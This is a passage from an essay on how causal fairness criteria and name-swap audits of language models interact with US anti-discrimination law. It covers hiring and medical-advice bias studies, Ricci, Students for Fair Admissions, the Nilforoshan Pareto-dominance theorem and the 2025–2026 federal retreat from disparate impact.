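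A lender who marks down an application because of the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood is using race openly, though it is the race of the applicant's neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as a neutral variable that stands in for race, but this percentage is hardly neutral. A model that responded only to a street address would be a harder case.

The results for medical advice are more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, stating the patient's race and sex or suggesting them through names. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The estimates for strong painkillers were less precise than those for pain ratings, and in the smaller study they could not rule out differences of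 about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model, the same white male patient received the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

### What else a name suggests

Names can suggest social class and age as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class, but this may not hold for language models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that people don't always read a name as the researcher intends. If a model doesn't connect a name with a race, finding no difference is only weak evidence that it treats races alike. Using many names for each group helps separate the effect of race from the effect of one unusual name.

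Other signals of race can give different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal rights. They signalled that the user was Black or white through names, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and also compared African American English with standard English. Names produced almost no average difference between the groups, but dialect and explicit statements often produced one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the difference also depended on the signal. An audit based only on names could therefore fail to detect that a model treats people differently because of how they write.

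### What a swap could prove in a disparate treatment claim

A rejected applicant could ask the court to have her file rerun under a man's name. If the program is deterministic and advances her under that name, her perceived sex was a but-for cause of its decision, provided that other men's names give the same result and other women's names don't. The rerun would be much stronger evidence about one person than the hiring statistics in *Hazelwood*, which showed a large shortfall but not which applicants would otherwise have been hired.

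If the program is partly random, reruns can still show how likely it is that her sex made the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program advances her file in 50 of 100 runs under her own name and in 80 of 100 under a man's. The man's name succeeds 30 more times, and those extra successes must come from the 50 percent of cases in which hers fails. The chance that she would have advanced as a man, given that the program rejected her, is therefore at least

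(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 60 percent

This is above the "more likely than not" standard. If the man's name succeeded only 55 times, the minimum would be 10 percent, and the reruns alone would not prove her claim.

The reruns must use the same model, instructions and settings as the original decision, because the experiments show that changing any of these can change the result. This may be impossible by the time a case reaches court. Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up experiment because it had been retired. The plaintiff would also have to show that the employer followed the program's recommendation, and US courts may still require proof that someone intended to discriminate.

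White and male applicants can use the same evidence, and after *Ames* they do not have to meet a higher standard than other applicants. In most of the recent hiring experiments that found a preference, it favored Black or female applicants.

An employer could also show that swapping the name on a file changed nothing, which would be good evidence that the program did not respond to that name, but not that it ignored race or sex. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models then favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A program that never receives names would pass every name-swap test but could still respond to the college.

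## What happens when a model is made to satisfy a causal criterion

An audit can show that a program responds to an applicant's race or sex, but correcting the program carries legal risks of its own. To remove an attribute's effect, a developer usually needs to know each person's value for it, either while training the model or every time the model makes a decision.

The invented hiring program shows why. It scores applicants on experience, hobbies and sex by S = 5E + 3H + 4A, and its counterfactually fair alternative is 5U + 3V, based on the background factors behind experience and hobbies. No application form lists U and V, so the program has to work them out from the CV and the applicant's sex:

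U = E − 4 − 2A

V = H − 1 − 2A

5U + 3V = 5E + 3H − 16A − 23

The new formula takes 16 points off every man, because the causal model implies that being a man added 16 points to his CV. (It also takes 23 points off everyone, which doesn't change the ranking.) This is why the woman in the earlier example scored 8 and a man with an identical CV scored −8. A test for direct effects would find discrimination against men four times as large as the original discrimination against women.

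This use of the attribute is deliberate. Silva writes in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that he and his co-authors wrote the definition partly to show that a fair predictor should take the attribute into account. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the same four researchers had criticized demographic parity because it can require treating otherwise similar people differently, and they noted that the law sometimes prohibits this. Their own criterion has the same problem here. A predictor that uses only recorded non-descendants of sex would avoid the problem, but this program has no such inputs.

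A developer who wants to remove only the direct effect needs data on sex during training but not afterwards. If she fits a linear model to the old scores using experience, hobbies and sex, she recovers their weights of 5, 3 and 4 exactly. She can then drop the sex term and score everyone by 5E + 3H. This program gives identical CVs the same score. Because she had data on sex during training, it also avoids the inflated weights of the earlier program, which was trained without that data.

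Removing an effect usually makes a model worse at predicting past outcomes. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) divide both the lost accuracy and the reduction in the gap between groups into parts for the direct and indirect effects, so a designer can see how removing each effect changes both. But some of the lost accuracy may appear only because the past outcomes were unfair. At the startup that paid men 1 extra, suppose half of the employees are men. A model that includes the bonus predicts the old salaries with a mean squared error of 1, while a model that gives everyone 0.5 instead has an error of 1.25. If the executive had given everyone 0.5, the two errors would swap. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier research with a similar result, in which fairer models were also more accurate when tested against simulated fair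 outcomes.

### Measuring, choosing and adjusting

The legal risk depends on what a company does about a disparity. Measuring it is the safest step because it changes nobody's score. Even so, federal policy has begun to discourage such measurement in some areas. Banks and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order repealed guidance that encouraged schools to analyse racial data on student discipline.

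Choosing a model because of its effect on racial groups is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates as a group outscored Black candidates, so the city discarded the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Justice Scalia added that the disparate impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales", and he expected a "war" between them and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

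Banks and colleagues apply *Ricci* to an employer that tests a screening model and finds that it selects white applicants far more often than Black applicants. They think a court could find racial discrimination if the employer responded by retraining the model on reweighted data or by switching to a less accurate model with a smaller gap.

They also mention a narrower reading. Many of the New Haven firefighters had studied for months for an exam that the city then discarded, whereas nobody studies for a particular version of a hiring algorithm. The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer who compares several models before using any of them is closer to an employer designing a test. But the law is unsettled. In 2024, dissenting from the Court's decision not to hear a case, Justice Alito argued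 that a school can be discriminating intentionally if it adopts neutral admission rules in order to change its racial makeup.

Adjusting individual scores, as in the 16-point deduction, is the riskiest step. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For universities, the main authority is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government body to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies the same limits to private universities that take federal money.

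Ho and Xiang (2020) warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would probably regard fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". The admissions cases called for individual consideration of each applicant and barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. An article published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, compares the adjustments made by fairness methods to a point system.

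A counterfactual correction is especially open to this objection because it usually estimates the effect of an attribute from group averages. The hiring formula subtracts 16 points from the score of a man whose sex never helped him. Under *Students for Fair Admissions*, a university may still consider an applicant's own account of how race affected her life, but that account is evidence about her rather than an estimate for her group.

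### Arguments for race-aware design

Xiang worries that courts could permit biased algorithms and prohibit the methods that correct them. She thinks causal reasoning offers a way to avoid this, because it distinguishes between using race to make a disparity worse and using it to cancel an effect of race in the data. She also cites a 2018 study of college admissions in which giving a model data on race improved the predicted grades of the admitted students and could also raise the share who were Black.

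Xiang's argument fits the words "because of", but it would require courts to consider the purpose of a racial adjustment. Recent Supreme Court majorities have refused to treat well-meant uses of race more leniently, a problem Ho and Xiang acknowledge in their article. They find more support for such adjustments in the cases on government contracts, which allow a government body to use a race-based remedy for its own discrimination. The body would need evidence of how much of a disparity it caused.

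In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim (2022) questions whether most corrections are affirmative action. She objects that the label implies that a correction discriminates against white people and must be justified under a demanding standard. The label also suggests that an algorithm was neutral until somebody considered race, although its designers had already made many choices about data and goals. In her view, a designer who takes race into account to prevent bias has not necessarily discriminated against anyone.

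This argument is convincing for the men's 4-point bonus. Men have no right to extra points for being men, so deleting the bonus takes nothing from them that they were entitled to, even though the developer needed data on sex to find it. The argument is weaker for the 16-point deduction, because a man with seven years of experience really has that experience, and the employer may have a good reason to value it.

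In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) defends some corrections even if they count as affirmative action. His example is a model that predicts which applicants for promotion would succeed as captain and uses race to offset the disparity it would otherwise produce. He argues that a voluntary program of this kind should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting test scores. For public employers, he thinks at least some forms would also survive strict scrutiny, as narrowly tailored ways to reduce the effects of past discrimination.

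Bent's constitutional argument has become harder to defend since 2020. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which the Voting Rights Act calls for drawing districts by race, and told courts to focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, an unsigned order referred to "our colorblind Constitution". Neither decision concerned employment, but Banks and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply there, so that race could be taken into account only to counter intentional discrimination.

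Causal evidence would then matter more to a company defending a correction. Evidence that race directly affected earlier managers' decisions would support its case better than a gap in selection rates, especially if the data include everything the managers considered.

### A theorem about causally fair policies

A correction that is legal may still be a bad idea. Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that policies built to satisfy causal criteria are typically worse for everyone in a broad class of stakeholders.

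They imagine a college that has a limited number of places and sees only each applicant's race and test score. In their causal graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. Preparation also affects test scores, as well as the chance of graduating. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × T(x)

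where T(x) is 1 for members of an underrepresented target group and 0 for everyone else. The number λ, which is zero or more, expresses how much somebody values diversity compared with graduation. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if another policy within the same limit on places is better for every value of λ.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 places, with 500 applicants in the target group and 500 in the other group. In the target group, 200 applicants have high scores, compared with 300 in the other group. High scorers have an 80 percent chance of graduating and low scorers have a 40 percent chance. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three policies.

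| Policy | Admitted from target group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 250 | 300 |
| All high scorers | 200 | 400 |
| 200 high and 60 low scorers from the target group, 240 high scorers from the other | 260 | 376 |

In the paper's main example, which has 100,000 simulated applicants, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit students by lottery, with the same chance for every applicant whatever their race or test score. Another policy produces more graduates and more diversity than the lottery, so anyone who values either would prefer it.

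The proof is short. Let d be the chance of admission, and suppose the college wants to admit every high scorer in the target group. Counterfactual fairness requires such an applicant to have the same chance as a member of the other group. Her score might then have been different, say high with probability 0.9 and low with probability 0.1. So

1 = 0.9 × d(other group, high) + 0.1 × d(other group, low)

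An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if all of them equal 1, so the college must admit everyone in the other group. Any low scorer in the target group would then have got in as a member of the other group, so the college must admit her too. But there are not enough places for everyone. The same reasoning applies if the highest chance of admission is below 1, because every applicant must then have that same chance. The only solution is to give all 1,000 applicants a chance of one half.

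The result requires that a change of race could turn any test score into any other. If the college also knew something that race does not affect, such as age in this graph, it could use only that and would have to ignore students' test scores. The result does not hold if changing race shifts every score by the same amount. The hiring program is one such exception, because every woman would have had exactly two more years of experience as a man, and the 16-point deduction cancels the shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect fixed shifts to be rare, since race probably affects people's scores differently.

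A more general theorem covers three families of criteria:

- **Counterfactual equalized odds:** among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each race, and it does the same among those who would not graduate.
- **Conditional principal fairness:** the college admits the same share of each race among applicants who match on chosen facts and on whether they would graduate if admitted and if rejected.
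- **Path-specific fairness**, with counterfactual fairness as a special case.

For almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. Here, "almost every" means that the exceptions are as unlikely as a random number between 0 and 1 being exactly one half.

Counterfactual equalized odds shows why. Every efficient policy ranks the applicants within each race by u(x) and admits those above a cutoff for that race. With two races, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate determine both cutoffs, so the admission rates among applicants who would not graduate can match only by coincidence. The same reasoning applies to ordinary equalized odds, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer statistical criteria.

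A weaker criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no efficient policy does so in some common situations where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

### Replies to the theorem

The class of stakeholders includes people who value graduation and diversity in any proportion, but excludes anyone who thinks it wrong in itself to treat applicants differently because of race. Disparate treatment law protects individuals from such treatment even when it would improve overall results, so a policy's effect on total graduation does not show whether the policy is lawful.

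The better policies also tend to use a different test-score cutoff for each race, which *Students for Fair Admissions* appears to rule out for universities. Admitting all high scorers is the only selective policy in the table that ignores race. It passes a test for direct effects, and neither of the other policies beats it on both counts. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to counterfactual fairness as a decision rule, but a much weaker objection to the direct effect as a test for disparate treatment.

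Silva answers complaints of this kind, though he does not discuss the theorem. He says counterfactual fairness determines which information a prediction may use, and that anyone who expects it to guarantee efficient decisions has misunderstood it. A college could make fair predictions first and then apply other goals, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. Separating the two steps is reasonable, but the final decisions may then not be counterfactually fair, and those are the decisions a rejected applicant would challenge.

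Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and write the preference for diversity into the goal. They would still need causal reasoning to predict the effects of each decision. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, develop this idea by asking whether the goal is fair. They call a goal fair if someone who already knew the features that ought to matter would gain nothing by also learning the protected attribute.

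Their example is an employer who wants to maximize the number of satisfied customers. Even if the employer knew how well each applicant would work, it would still gain by knowing who would take parental leave, so the goal is unfair. Counterfactual fairness does not detect this, because future leave has no effect on a job application. With parental leave as the protected attribute, a program that used age and gender to guess who would take leave would pass.

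Jørgensen and colleagues also simulate a university that admits half of 100,000 applicants. They treat the score on a maths test as the feature that ought to matter, and subtract 0.07 from the value of admitting each majority applicant to make the goal fair. The number of minority students admitted rises from 11,057 to 13,114, while the number of graduates falls only from 25,670 to 25,573. This gives a reason to choose one value of λ over another. But if the university treats graduation itself as the feature that ought to matter, the original goal is already fair and needs no adjustment. The 0.07 is also a fixed numerical weight for group membership, so US courts would probably reject it if the groups were racial.

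*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding policies that balance fair decisions, fair outcomes and the decision-maker's own objective. The authors tested it on data from Belgian car insurance and a training programme for entrepreneurs, and report that it improved both kinds of fairness with only a modest loss of revenue. Because fairness is one of the goals, a policy that gives up some revenue for it can be efficient. That suits an insurer setting its own priorities, but Title VII does not let an employer accept a little disparate treatment for higher profits.

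### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the US government has tried to end most disparate impact enforcement, which leaves disparate treatment to carry more of the weight. Banks and colleagues describe the main steps:

| Date | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive Order 14281 | Tells agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to reconsider pending cases |
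| December 2025 | Justice Department rule on Title VI | Removes disparate impact from the department's regulations for programs that receive federal money |
| 9 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel opinion on Title VII | Calls the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race |
| 12 June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel opinion on credit | Concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability |

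Credit and housing regulators have also moved away from disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began removing disparate impact from its equal credit rule, and in January 2026 HUD began withdrawing its own disparate impact regulations.

These measures do not repeal any statute. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the law in 1991. Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel do not bind courts, so workers and job applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are doing. Tenants and home buyers can too, because *Inclusive Communities* allows such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

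People in federally funded programs have fewer options. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. Suppose a program funded by the Justice Department turns down a Black applicant because of her neighbourhood. Under Title VI, she would now have to show that someone chose that factor because of race. An audit that found only an indirect effect of race would not be enough.

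States can also enforce their own disparate impact laws. In *When Machines Discriminate*, a report published by a civil rights group, Bains argues that state and private enforcement can make up for some of the federal retreat. The administration is trying to limit state enforcement too. After failing to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to argue that existing federal law already overrides them.

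The retreat may also make it harder to defend a correction. Under *Ricci*, an employer that changes its selection process because of race needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Employers can still face that liability in private lawsuits under Title VII. But if courts adopt the June 2026 opinion's narrower reading of disparate impact, an employer would also need evidence that the practice reflects intentional discrimination.
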